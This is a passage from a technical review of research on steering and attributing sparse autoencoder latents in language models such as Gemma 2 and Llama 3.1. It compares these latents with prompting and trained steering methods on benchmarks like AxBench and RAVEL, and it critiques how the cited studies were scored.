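| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The gradient predicts the sign of an ablation's effect very well, but in the Gemma models it predicts the size only moderately well.

The probe's figures look worse than guessing because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a wrong sign. The probe predicts zero whenever a latent is inactive at the final token, which is common. A fairer comparison uses only the 331 pairs of latent and task for which the probe and the gradient both predicted a non-negligible average effect. The two predictions had the same sign for 217 of these pairs, or about two-thirds.

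Using activations from more positions did not solve the problem. Probes based on averages over the whole prompt rarely predicted zero, but they still typically overstated the attribution by a factor of 3 to 18. Their predictions also had the opposite sign to the attribution for 16–54% of latents, depending on the model and the type of average.

On one prompt, the latent that FDFI ranked first affected the output much less than the one it ranked 23rd. Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349, and FDFI selected 39 latents for this task. Ablating the top-ranked latent raises the probability only to 0.353, although it changes the residual stream four times as much as ablating the 23rd. Ablating the 23rd raises the probability to 0.403, so that latent had been suppressing the correct answer. In standardised units of log-probability, the gradient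 predicted a change of 0.012 for the top-ranked latent and 0.224 for the 23rd, close to the actual changes of 0.015 and 0.201.

The example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is, because Guo and colleagues chose it after seeing their overall results. Their rule limited the choice to tasks where the latents selected by attribution were the more influential set. The same two latents mattered less on other prompts. For "Most people in Lebanon speak", ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised the probability of "Arabic" only from 0.448 to 0.462, and ablating the top-ranked one barely changed it.

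### What happens with larger edits

Gradient estimates become less accurate as the edit grows, because the gradient changes along the way. Guo and colleagues measured this by steering with the FDFI-selected latents at increasing strengths. When they moved the residual stream by each latent's maximum observed activation, the estimate still had the right sign for about 95–98% of latents, but its error was more than half the estimate's size for 4–24%, depending on the model. At five times the maximum, the error was that large for 65–74%.

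Steering demonstrations, including those with the Golden Gate Bridge and Eiffel Tower latents, often use strengths above a latent's maximum activation. In tests by Guo and colleagues, steering at the maximum changed the first token of the model's preferred answer in 5–22% of cases, compared with 30–68% at five times the maximum. The estimate therefore tends to fail at the strengths where steering more often changes what the model says. The errors may also be larger than reported, because the test averaged the responses to pushing in opposite directions, which cancels some errors.

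The loss of accuracy also affects which latent a researcher would choose. For 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked whether each method's top-ranked latent was the one with the largest response per unit of steering. Choosing at random would pick that latent in about 3.3 of the 28 combinations.

| Ranking method | One standard deviation of the latent's score | One times maximum activation | Twice maximum | Five times maximum |
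|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 28 | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| FDFI | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Probe slope | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The two activation-based rankings did no better than chance at any of these strengths. But all the candidates had already been selected using FDFI, so the table shows only that FDFI can't identify the best among them. It might still be useful for drawing up the shortlist.

A separate comparison by Guo and colleagues suggests that attribution finds latents with larger effects than correlation, rank tests or probe slopes do. They used each method to choose sets of up to ten latents, then ablated each set on prompts not used to choose it, except that FDFI's selection came from the separate selection data. The sets chosen by attribution had a larger average effect than those chosen by correlation, rank test or probe slope in all 28 combinations of model and task. Attribution also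 beat FDFI in 23 of the 28, but the average advantage was too uncertain to rule out no difference, and on Gemma 2 2B the FDFI sets had the larger average effect. The comparison gives attribution an advantage, because attribution chooses latents for the same kind of effect that the test measures. Also, someone steering a model does not always want a large effect on the answer's probability.

### Do latents with better labels steer better?

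The experiments above concern latents that track a particular answer. Two studies measured different things and reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether latents whose labels accurately predict when they fire are also better for steering.

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) find a positive association between the two. (They are a different group from OpenAI's Wang and colleagues.) They trained 90 SAEs on the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, varying the type of SAE and the number of active latents per token. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe each latent from passages that activate it, then predict which of 14 other passages would also activate it. The score was the share of correct predictions.

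They scored steering with the method from AxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which a language model judges how well steered text expresses the intended concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. They tried six strengths for each latent, chose the best on five instructions and tested it on five others. They then averaged both scores over 100 latents from each SAE and compared the two resulting rankings of the SAEs using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of SAE pairs that both scores rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders.

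The correlation was 0.30, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The association was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token and disappeared among those with several hundred.

This result concerns whole SAEs, not individual latents. A well-trained SAE might have clearer latents and better steering overall, even if its clearest latents are not the best ones to steer with. The steering score also depends partly on the label. If the label is wrong, the judge will look for the wrong concept and give a low score, even if the latent has a strong and consistent effect.

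Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. They report that the link between interpretability and steering vanished, with a correlation of −0.07. But this correlation is between interpretability and the percentage improvement in steering from selection, not the steering score afterwards. An SAE that already steered well has less room for a large percentage improvement, so the correlation doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant among the selected latents.

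*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) reports a slight negative correlation among individual latents from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. To measure interpretability, they gave a language model a latent's label and a passage with some tokens marked, and asked whether the marked tokens were the ones that activate the latent.

To measure the effect, they used a separate description. A language model saw which tokens became more likely when they amplified the latent and summarised the pattern. They then generated short texts with and without steering and calculated

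$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{description} \mid \text{steered text})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{description} \mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

where another language model supplied the probabilities. The score is high if the steered text makes the description much more plausible than normal text does. As a check, they ran the same test on random directions and on descriptions that they had shuffled between latents, and both scored lower.

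This score measures how easy an effect is to describe, not how large it is. Paulo and colleagues adjusted the steering strength for each latent until the model's output probabilities changed by a set amount. A latent that needed very strong steering to reach that amount could therefore score as well as one that needed only weak steering.

The negative correlation fits the distinction between input-side and output-side latents. For example, one latent in layer 32 promotes words associated with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern. When a language model used the latent's ordinary label to identify activating passages, it scored only 0.6, where guessing would give about 0.5. The correlation was weak in the early layers, where few latents had easily described effects, and in the last layer, for unclear reasons.

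The two findings are compatible because SAEs with clearer labels may steer somewhat better on average even though some latents with unclear labels have easily recognisable effects. Neither study shows whether, within one SAE, latents with more accurate labels are better at making the model write about the labelled concept. Wang and colleagues scored individual latents on both label accuracy and steering before averaging, so comparing those scores within each SAE would test this directly.

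## How does steering with latents compare with prompting and trained methods?

Someone who wants a model to write about a subject can ask it to, or fine-tune it on examples. Amplifying a latent is only useful if it works better than these methods or offers something they lack. Early demonstrations rarely included such a comparison. The first large one appeared in January 2025, and latents performed badly. Later tests have found a smaller gap, though some of them used concepts better suited to latents.

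### How AxBench works

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared about a dozen ways of steering the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each of two layers per model, they took 500 latents from Gemma Scope SAEs, along with their Neuronpedia labels, most of which GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini had written. They used each label as a concept that every method had to work into the model's replies. Typical examples are "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts" and "Layout attributes in a UI design context".

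For each concept, the model answered ten general instructions at 14 different steering strengths, each a multiple of the latent's highest recorded activation. Wu and colleagues used five of the instructions to choose the best strength for that concept and the other five to test it. They did not apply a penalty for repeated words, because ordinary users don't. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, such a penalty had made steered text more fluent, so leaving it out may have lowered the scores.

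GPT-4o mini then gave each reply three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for whether it clearly included the concept, whether it related to the instruction and whether it was fluent. It was prompted separately for each score and wrote a short explanation before giving it. When Wu and colleagues tried a single combined prompt, the judge tended to overlook a missing concept if the reply followed the instruction.

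The overall score for a reply is the harmonic mean of the concept score $c$, the instruction score $i$ and the fluency score $f$:

$$H = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

If any of the three scores is zero, $H$ is zero. Wu and colleagues show several replies to a request to explain natural selection, where the target concept was positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences. The prompted model compared evolution to an artist chiselling a sculpture and scored 1, 2 and 2, so $H = 3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5$. With the latent amplified, the model called natural selection "a resounding success" and praised its participants for their enthusiasm, scoring 1, 1 and 2, which gives $H = 1.2$. A third reply, from a trained method at low strength, explained natural selection without expressing the concept. It scored 0, 2 and 1, so $H$ is 0 even though the ordinary average is 1.

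This rule stops a method from scoring well by ignoring the instruction and repeating one word, or by ignoring the concept and answering normally. But if the judge mistakenly gives a single zero, an otherwise good reply gets an overall score of zero.

### The original results

The table gives the average overall scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | How it works | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
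| Prompting | GPT-4o mini writes a prompt telling the model to include the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the model's weights on replies that express the concept | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction that detects the concept and makes such replies more likely when added | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | Adds the average activation on text with the concept minus the average on text without it | 0.322 | 0.158 |
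| SAE latents | Adds the decoder direction of the latent that has the label | 0.191 | 0.140 |

A reply with no zeros scores at least 1 overall, so the average of 0.191 for steering with latents at layer 20 means that at least 81% of those replies got a zero on at least one part of the score. At layer 31, at least 86% did. More than half of the prompted replies had no zeros.

At layer 31, difference of means beat latents on only 52% of concepts, counting ties as half a win. ReFT-r1 scored much higher than latents even though it also steers by adding a single direction to the residual stream, which shows that one direction can do far better than the labelled latent usually does. It does have the advantage of training on 144 examples per concept, although Wu and colleagues put the cost of this at less than a cent.

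They also used the same training examples to choose, for each concept, the latent whose activation best separated text with the concept from text without it. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, this raised the chance that a text with the concept activated the latent more strongly than one without it from 63% to 92%, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.191 to 0.186. The difference between a latent's encoder and decoder would suggest that better detection need not improve steering.

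Clamping did not help either, averaging 0.088 across the four layers tested in the two models, compared with 0.165 for adding the decoder direction. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, clamping worked slightly better than adding, so which method works better may depend on the latent or on how the experimenter sets the strength.

### Was the comparison fair?

A latent with a strong effect still scores badly if its label, which comes from the text that activates it, doesn't describe that effect. A misleading label does little harm to the other methods, because the prompt-writer works from the label and GPT-4o mini generates the training examples from it. Wu and colleagues accept that the latents' poor result is partly due to the labelling, which they describe as skewed towards individual tokens.

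Jørgensen and Hansen tested this objection by finding new labels for latents in two layers of Gemma 2 9B. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and checked how well a threshold on that share predicted each tag. They dropped rare tags and latents with very low output scores, kept the 50 best matches per forum, and ran the AxBench evaluation on those. On several forums, the latents came close to the score Wu and colleagues reported for LoRA but remained below prompting.

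Much of this improvement may come from easier concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, and LoRA might have too, but Jørgensen and Hansen compared their results with LoRA's scores on the old labels. They also kept only topics for which the SAE had a well-matched latent, whereas AxBench fixes the concept first. This could explain why matching latents to concepts by activation worked for them and not for Wu and colleagues. Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that some latents steer about as well as a trained method, but not that an SAE will have such a latent for whatever concept a user wants.

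Wu and colleagues state that they chose AxBench's steering strength separately for every concept, which contradicts Jørgensen and Hansen's further objection that AxBench used one strength for all latents. A better objection is that Wu and colleagues based the choice on five replies at each strength, which is few when four in five replies score zero. Jørgensen and Hansen generated 20.

The steering procedure evidently matters a good deal. Arad and colleagues steered with unselected latents on the AxBench concepts and got scores of 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31, up from the original 0.191 and 0.140. Selecting latents by output score raised the scores to as much as 0.546 and 0.470. At layer 31, even the unselected latents were close to ReFT-r1's original 0.401. Both groups used the same concepts, so the difference probably comes from how each group applied the steering and set its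 strength.

**The judge.** According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), the AxBench researchers had five people each score 30 steered replies from Gemma 2 9B. The judge's scores correlated with a person's at 0.58, and two people's scores correlated at 0.57. The judge was therefore about as reliable as a human rater, but the human raters didn't agree very closely. Averaging over 500 concepts removes most random error but not a consistent bias, and Jørgensen and Hansen found several replies that matched the label but got a zero for concept. In their small trial, Danish students rated some aspects more generously than the judge did, but the results gave no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method.

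The scores for one of the examples printed in *AxBench* also seem wrong. The reply is full of laughter, picnics and music and never mentions natural selection, but it has a concept score of 0 and an instruction score of 2, when you would expect the reverse. The previous example has identical scores, so this may be a copying error rather than the judge's mistake, and the overall score would be zero either way.

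GPT-4o mini wrote the steering prompts and the training examples and also judged the replies, so it may have given higher scores to text that expressed a concept the way its own text would. Any such bias would raise the scores of prompting and the trained methods, but not those of latents.

Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting an unfair standard because Gemma's developers trained these models to follow instructions, and they describe steering with a latent as "controlled damage". Their objection is reasonable if the question is whether latents are causal, because a model's obedience to a prompt is not evidence either way. It doesn't justify latents as a practical tool, since anyone choosing a method can use the training the model already has. Prompting also improved more with the larger model, scoring about 0.7 on Gemma 2 2B and over 1.07 on the 9B version, while latents scored under 0.2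 on both.

### An earlier test on one task

Makelov and colleagues compared latents with supervised directions in 2024, in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They used GPT-2 small and the kind of sentence about giving objects that Munigety later studied. To get a direction for each name, they averaged the activations over sentences where that name was the answer and subtracted the average over all sentences. Replacing the direction for "Mary" with the one for "Mike" made the model behave as if it had read "Mike".

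They then tested how closely an SAE could reproduce this edit by removing a few latents and adding others. Their first SAEs did much worse than the supervised directions, but better-trained ones came close, even when the edit exchanged only two latents. Results were noticeably worse when the researchers chose latents by what those latents detected instead of by how close they brought the activations to the intended state.

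The setting favoured SAEs. They were trained on sentences from the task itself, and most were applied to attention-head outputs rather than the residual stream. A general-purpose SAE has to divide its latents among everything in ordinary text, and may have none that matches a given edit.

### Using the SAE to measure instead of steer

In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) use the autoencoder's encoder to measure what a steering vector does, then construct a vector with the desired effect. They therefore don't rely on a latent's decoder direction to produce what its encoder detects.

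A vector's effect was measured by generating many short texts with and without it, running both sets through the unmodified Gemma 2 2B, and recording how the average activation of each latent in layer 12 differed. Some latents, like those in DAFI's shift group, promoted something other than what they detect. For example, one fires on a month that follows a day, as in "1st of January", but steering with it makes the model write the digits of years.

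Chalnev and colleagues measured the effects of 50,000 steering vectors in this way and fitted a linear function that predicts the effects $\hat{y}$ from the vector $x$:

$$\hat{y} = xM + b$$

To target latent $j$, they start with $M_j$, the column of $M$ that predicts that latent's activation. They then subtract a direction associated with $b$, which represents side effects that steering vectors tend to share:

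$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j \rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb \rVert}$$

They tested the method on nine subjects by having the model continue the words "I think". GPT-4o mini rated how well the text matched the subject and how coherent it was. The score was the product of the two ratings, each scaled from 0 to 1. At the best steering strength for each subject, the targeted vectors averaged 0.360, difference of means 0.217 and the latents' own decoder directions 0.129. For London, the decoder direction scored 0.006, against 0.538 for the targeted vector. The decoder direction beat difference of means on just two subjects, praise and weddings.

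The encoder can evidently identify text about London even when steering with the decoder direction can't make the model write any. An SAE's latents may therefore be useful for defining a steering goal even if they are poor at reaching it. Setting up the method requires generating text for tens of thousands of vectors, but the same fitted function then works for every latent in the SAE. On Gemma 2 9B, targeted vectors were still the best on average, though difference of means sometimes beat them.

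### Switching the output language

Latents do much better at changing the language of the output. In *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that were more active on sentences in one language than on translations of those sentences into five others. They steered three base models (models without instruction training) by adding the decoder direction of such a latent to the residual stream. For comparison, they also steered with individual neurons tied to a language, using an earlier method by Kojima and colleagues.

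The first task was to translate English sentences into German, Spanish, French, Japanese or Chinese. The prompt named the target language only in the prompting condition. BLEU measures how much a translation's wording overlaps with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table averages the published results over the five languages.

| Model | Measure | Prompting | Neurons | Latents |
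|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Correct language | 98% | 5% | 96% |
| | BLEU | 30.9 | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Correct language | 97% | 25% | 91% |
| | BLEU | 34.8 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct language | 95% | 45% | 91% |
| | BLEU | 30.7 | 11.2 | 14.8 |

The latents switched the language almost as reliably as a prompt, but with far lower BLEU scores. Zwirner and colleagues say the steered models mostly translated the sentence correctly and then added meaningless text.

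In the second task, Llama 3.1 8B read a passage and a question in English and had to answer in another language. Here prompting was much weaker:

| Language | Prompt only | Latent only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 36% | 38% | 84% |
| Spanish | 29% | 80% | 95% |
| Chinese | 20% | 82% | 96% |

These are the shares of answers in the right language. Using steering and prompting together also gave the highest share of correct answers overall, such as 60% in German, compared with 27% for either method alone. So steering can improve on prompting alone, at least in a base model that often ignores the prompt. An instruction-tuned model would probably have followed the prompt more often, leaving less room for improvement.

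For the translation task, Zwirner and colleagues considered the top three latents in every layer and reported the best one, so a latent chosen in advance would do somewhat worse. Language is also an unusually favourable target for steering, because it affects every word of the output and parallel translations make it easy to find latents that respond to the language and not the content. Few of the AxBench concepts have either advantage.

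### Partly random SAEs

These comparisons don't show whether a latent works because training found a direction that the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three kinds of SAE that could learn very little. The first had fixed random decoder directions and a trained encoder. The second had a fixed random encoder. The third, called "soft-frozen", let each decoder direction move only as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above.

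They compared these SAEs with fully trained ones on a test of causal editing called RAVEL. The aim is to change one fact about a subject without changing others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. A training procedure picks a set of latents, and the experimenter replaces their activations on "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents per token:

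| SAE | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 19 | Llama 3 8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.720 | 0.512 | 0.533 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.728 | 0.509 | 0.519 |
| Random encoder | 0.641 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Random decoder | 0.562 | 0.492 | 0.486 |

Only the soft-frozen random baseline matched the trained SAE, at 0.73 against 0.72, though Korznikov and colleagues summarise the result as random baselines matching trained SAEs. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave every other fact intact. By that standard, the fully random decoder achieved little at layer 12. At the other two layers, even the trained SAE barely improved on doing nothing, so results from those layers are weak evidence about which SAE is better.

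The soft-frozen directions are also less random than they sound, because training could tilt each one substantially towards something useful. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which caps the similarity with a perpendicular direction at about 0.31, the score only fell to 0.681, so a modest tilt seems to be enough for this test.

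A good editing score still doesn't prove that an SAE has found the model's own concepts, because the soft-frozen SAE does just as well and can't have found them exactly. RAVEL allows many latents to be used together, so their combined effect may be in the right direction even if no single latent's is. The test is therefore weak evidence about steering with one labelled latent.

An accurate label doesn't show that a latent represents a concept the model has learned. Labels predicted latents' activations with 88% accuracy in the soft-frozen SAE and 90% in the trained SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs often get similar interpretability scores whether the language model is trained or has random weights, even though a model with random weights has learned no concepts.

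Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs, and no one seems to have replied directly yet. In earlier controls by Paulo and colleagues and by Vetter and colleagues, random directions or latents did worse than the tested latents. But neither group tried a soft-frozen SAE, whose latents might pass both tests.

AxBench has no random control. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) includes one in its steering test, where the judge receives an unsteered reply, one steered with the latent and one steered with a random direction of the same length, unlabelled and in shuffled order. A similar control would help interpret the original AxBench scores, because some of its concepts, such as "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", are so broad that an ordinary reply could express them by accident. In Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, even the direction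 along which texts with the concept vary most, which may be unrelated to the concept, scored 0.128. The latents' score of 0.191 may therefore be only slightly better than an arbitrary direction would achieve.

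## Does choosing latents by their output effect improve steering?

In most tests, latents with high output scores steer better than unselected ones. The output score measures how far amplifying a latent raises its own top logit-lens tokens. However, the gain is smaller than the published figures suggest, and one test showed no gain. Filtering can also reject the only latent an SAE has for a concept, which leaves the user unable to steer towards that concept.

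### Filtering by output score

Arad and colleagues first tested the filter on the random latents they had scored in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each latent, they had the model continue 50 neutral openings, such as "She saw a" and "The legend goes that", for up to 20 tokens. They did this at 12 steering factors and counted how many generated tokens were among the latent's 20 top logit-lens tokens, $L$. The average count over the set of texts $S$ is the latent's generation success:

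$$\mathrm{success} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} |\{t \in s : t \in L\}|$$

A model that repeated one listed word 20 times would get a success score of 20, so they discarded any steering factor that scored above 3. From the rest, they chose the factor with the highest ratio of success to perplexity, which is higher when another model assigns the text a lower probability.

Without a filter, success averaged about 0.5–0.6. Dropping latents with output scores below 0.01 removed about 60% of them and raised the average by about 0.4. Raising the threshold to 0.9 brought the average to 1.1–1.4. As a control, Arad and colleagues kept the same number of randomly chosen latents, which made no significant difference.

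Most latents with high output scores are in late layers, so the filter might have worked only by favouring those layers. A repeat of the test used only layers 16–25 of the 2B model and 24–41 of the 9B model. Average success in these layers was about 0.8 without the filter and again rose to 1.1–1.4 with it. Choosing a late layer therefore accounts for part of the gain, and filtering by output score adds more.

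But generation success counts the same 20 tokens that define the output score, and the prompt used for the score, "In my experience,", is one of the 50 openings. The test shows that a latent's effect on one token after one prompt predicts its effect on longer texts at other strengths, but not that high-scoring latents are better at expressing a concept. The prediction is still useful because the score is quick to compute. The "primary" latent, which makes the model write "school", would do badly on both measures for the same reason.

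### How much of the AxBench gain comes from filtering?

AxBench is a more independent test because a language model judges whether each reply expresses a labelled concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. Arad and colleagues ran it on Gemma 2 9B with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge.

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
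| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The strictest filter multiplies the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. The paper's "2–3x" improvement comes from comparing the filtered scores with AxBench's original results for latents, which were 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31. A little under a third of that improvement at layer 20, and three-quarters of it at layer 31, was already present before filtering.

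The unfiltered scores may be higher partly because of the steering procedure, but the two papers also combine the scores differently. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three scores for each reply and then averages over replies. Arad and colleagues first average each score over a concept's five test replies and then take the harmonic mean of those averages. Their method can never give a lower result than AxBench's and can give a much higher one.

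Suppose that two of the five replies dwell on the concept and ignore the instruction, scoring 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 1 for fluency. The other three answer the instruction fluently without the concept, scoring 0, 2 and 2. Every reply has a zero, so AxBench would score the latent 0. The three averages are 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, and their harmonic mean is

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.8} + \frac{1}{1.2} + \frac{1}{1.6}} \approx 1.11$$

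That is higher than AxBench's score for prompting, even though none of the five replies did what the user wanted. The example is extreme, but steering often produces some replies that ignore the instruction and others that lack the concept. Rescoring the same replies with AxBench's formula would show how much this affects the score.

The gain from filtering is less affected, since Arad and colleagues used the same formula with and without the filter. The comparison with other methods is more doubtful, because they took the other methods' scores from the original benchmark. They also report that filtered latents reach 90.7% of the best method's score at layer 20, but that percentage matches a comparison with LoRA. ReFT-r1 scored slightly higher than LoRA, and the filtered latents reach 87% of its score.

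### What filtering costs

Filtering removes some latents from the average without making any latent steer better. AxBench pairs each concept with one latent, so rejecting a latent also drops its concept. Arad and colleagues don't report how many AxBench concepts remain at each threshold. In their sample from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of latents, and the strictest AxBench filter used a threshold ten times as high.

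The rejected latents may still be of some use. If a fifth of the concepts at layer 20 passed the strictest filter, the other four-fifths must have averaged about 0.23 for the overall average to be 0.293. The filter would leave someone who needed one of those concepts with no latent instead of a weak one.

The remaining concepts may also be easier for every method. A latent can have a high output score only if steering can make the model write the latent's top tokens immediately, and a concept tied to a few such words is probably easy to prompt for. The published scores for prompting, LoRA and ReFT-r1 are averages over all 500 concepts, so a fairer comparison would recalculate them for only the concepts that pass the filter.

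This drawback is smaller when there are several candidate latents for the same concept, as with the eight Eiffel Tower latents in Llama, because the user can rank them by output score and still steer towards the concept. Arad and colleagues needed about 6 seconds to score each latent on one GPU. A shortlist therefore takes little time, but scoring every latent in an SAE with 16,000 of them would take about 27 hours.

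### Labels, strength and the choice of latent

Latents might have done badly on AxBench because their labels were wrong, their steering strengths were badly set, or better latents were available. Jørgensen and Hansen published a relabelling experiment in May 2026 that provides evidence on all three explanations. In their experiment, latents in Gemma 2 9B came close to LoRA with labels from several Stack Exchange forums.

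They scored how well each latent's activity on a post predicted the post's tags using a calibrated version of F1, a standard measure that is high only if a detector catches most true cases and raises few false alarms:

$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}\,FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of tagged posts that the latent detects, $FN$ is the number it misses, and $FP$ is the number of untagged posts on which it fires. The tag's true frequency is $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is an assumed frequency used for every tag so that common and rare tags are comparable. Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001, which penalises false alarms heavily. This favours latents that stay active through much of a post on their topic over latents that fire on a passing mention.

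They then clamped each matched latent to 20 different values, generated 20 replies at each, and chose the best value for that latent. They cross-validated the scores to avoid testing a value on the same replies they had used to choose it. In one example of successful steering, with the "alcohol" latent clamped, the model correctly gave the French for "good evening" and then warned the user about excessive drinking. The judge gave this reply 1.5 overall.

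Better steering strengths are unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement, since AxBench also chose a strength for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen also evaluated 100 random latents with their usual Neuronpedia labels, and the scores were broadly in line with AxBench's. If the strength setting had caused the improvement, these latents should have improved too. The random latents came from less sparse SAEs, but sparsity made little difference in a separate comparison.

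To separate the effect of the new labels from that of the choice of latents, Jørgensen and Hansen compared latents their method chose with random ones, using the original Neuronpedia labels for both. The chosen latents steered better, so part of the gain comes from the choice of latents. The new labels seem to help too. Steering came close to prompting on the concept score with the new labels, but was clearly behind with the Neuronpedia labels. If the new labels were just easier for the judge to recognise, prompting should have gained as much as steering, although it had less room to improve because the concept score can't exceed 2.

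The full method also rejected latents with output scores below 0.001, but dropping this filter made the results only modestly worse. Most of the method's success evidently came from choosing latents whose activations matched a topic well. A latent's output effect may still matter, because the filter was lenient and latents that match a popular topic well may tend to have acceptable output scores anyway.

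The results come from one model. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well when they tried the method with LlamaScope SAEs.

### Selecting latents by described effects

The output score tests a latent against its own logit-lens list rather than the concept the user wants. Liu and colleagues tested an alternative using DAFI, their agent for describing what activates a latent and what amplifying it promotes. For each of AxBench's 500 pairs of concepts and latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, a language model used DAFI's descriptions and scores to judge how well the latent was likely to steer. They compared the resulting ranking with a ranking by output score, using the same steered replies for both, so any difference had to come from the selection.

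They compared the rankings at every level of coverage, meaning the share of pairs kept. A good ranking has a high average steering score at low coverage, when only its top choices remain. At full coverage, every ranking has the same average, 0.140. The area under the curve of score against coverage summarises a ranking's performance across all levels. A random ranking would on average give a flat line at 0.140.

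The area with DAFI was 30.5% larger than with the output-score filter and 23.2% larger than with no filter. These figures imply that the output-score filter's area was about 5.6% smaller than with no filter (1.232 / 1.305 ≈ 0.944). The paper's appendix calls this a "null result", which is reasonable because a difference this small could be due to chance.

DAFI's advantage is also small in absolute terms. Its area corresponds to an average score of about 0.17, compared with 0.14 for no filter and about 0.7 for prompting on this model. DAFI also takes much more computation than the output score, using about 760,000 language-model tokens per latent in Liu and colleagues' main experiments.

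### Why the results differ

Liu and colleagues say their test differs from the one on Gemma 2 9B in the model's size, the judge, the sample of instructions and the rule for choosing the steering strength. When they used the ratio of generation success to perplexity to choose the strength on their own replies, the average score was 0.105, compared with 0.140 under AxBench's rule. AxBench's rule has an advantage because it chooses the strength using the same kind of score that the test reports.

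The smaller model also broke down at a lower steering factor. Its average score fell once the factor passed 2, and at 3 or more its replies were mostly repetition. Liu and colleagues found that latents with high output scores less reliably left the 2B model fluent and able to follow instructions. The output score may be partly responsible, because it is high when a latent makes a listed word very likely at a high steering factor, whether or not the model can then write a sensible sentence.

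However, model size and the judge can't be the whole explanation. In their study of 90 SAEs, Wang and colleagues also selected latents by output score and used GPT-4o mini as the judge, and they found a large gain on Gemma 2 2B. The table lists the three studies and the layer's approximate position in the network.

| Model and layer | Position | No filter | Output-score filter | Ratio | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
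| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Halfway | 0.133 | 0.233 | 1.75 | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, layer 17 | Halfway | 0.171 | 0.292 | 1.71 | Wang and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Halfway | 0.142 | 0.255 | 1.80 | Wang and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Halfway | 0.293 | 0.546 | 1.86 | Arad and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | Three-quarters | 0.387 | 0.470 | 1.21 | Arad and colleagues |
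| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Three-quarters | 0.140 | about 0.13 | 0.94 | Liu and colleagues |

The filter helped much more halfway through the network than three-quarters of the way through. This may be because more of the later latents already promote their listed tokens, so the filter has fewer bad ones to remove. But only two results come from later layers, and the last row isn't fully comparable with the others. It averages over all levels of coverage, including those where the filter removes almost nothing, which pulls the ratio towards 1.

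Wang and colleagues' figures may also be too favourable, because they tried subsets of several sizes for each SAE and kept the one that steered best. Some subsets contained only a few of the 100 latents. They chose the subset size this way for their own selection method, which is based on changes in the model's confidence, and then used the same size when they tested the output score.

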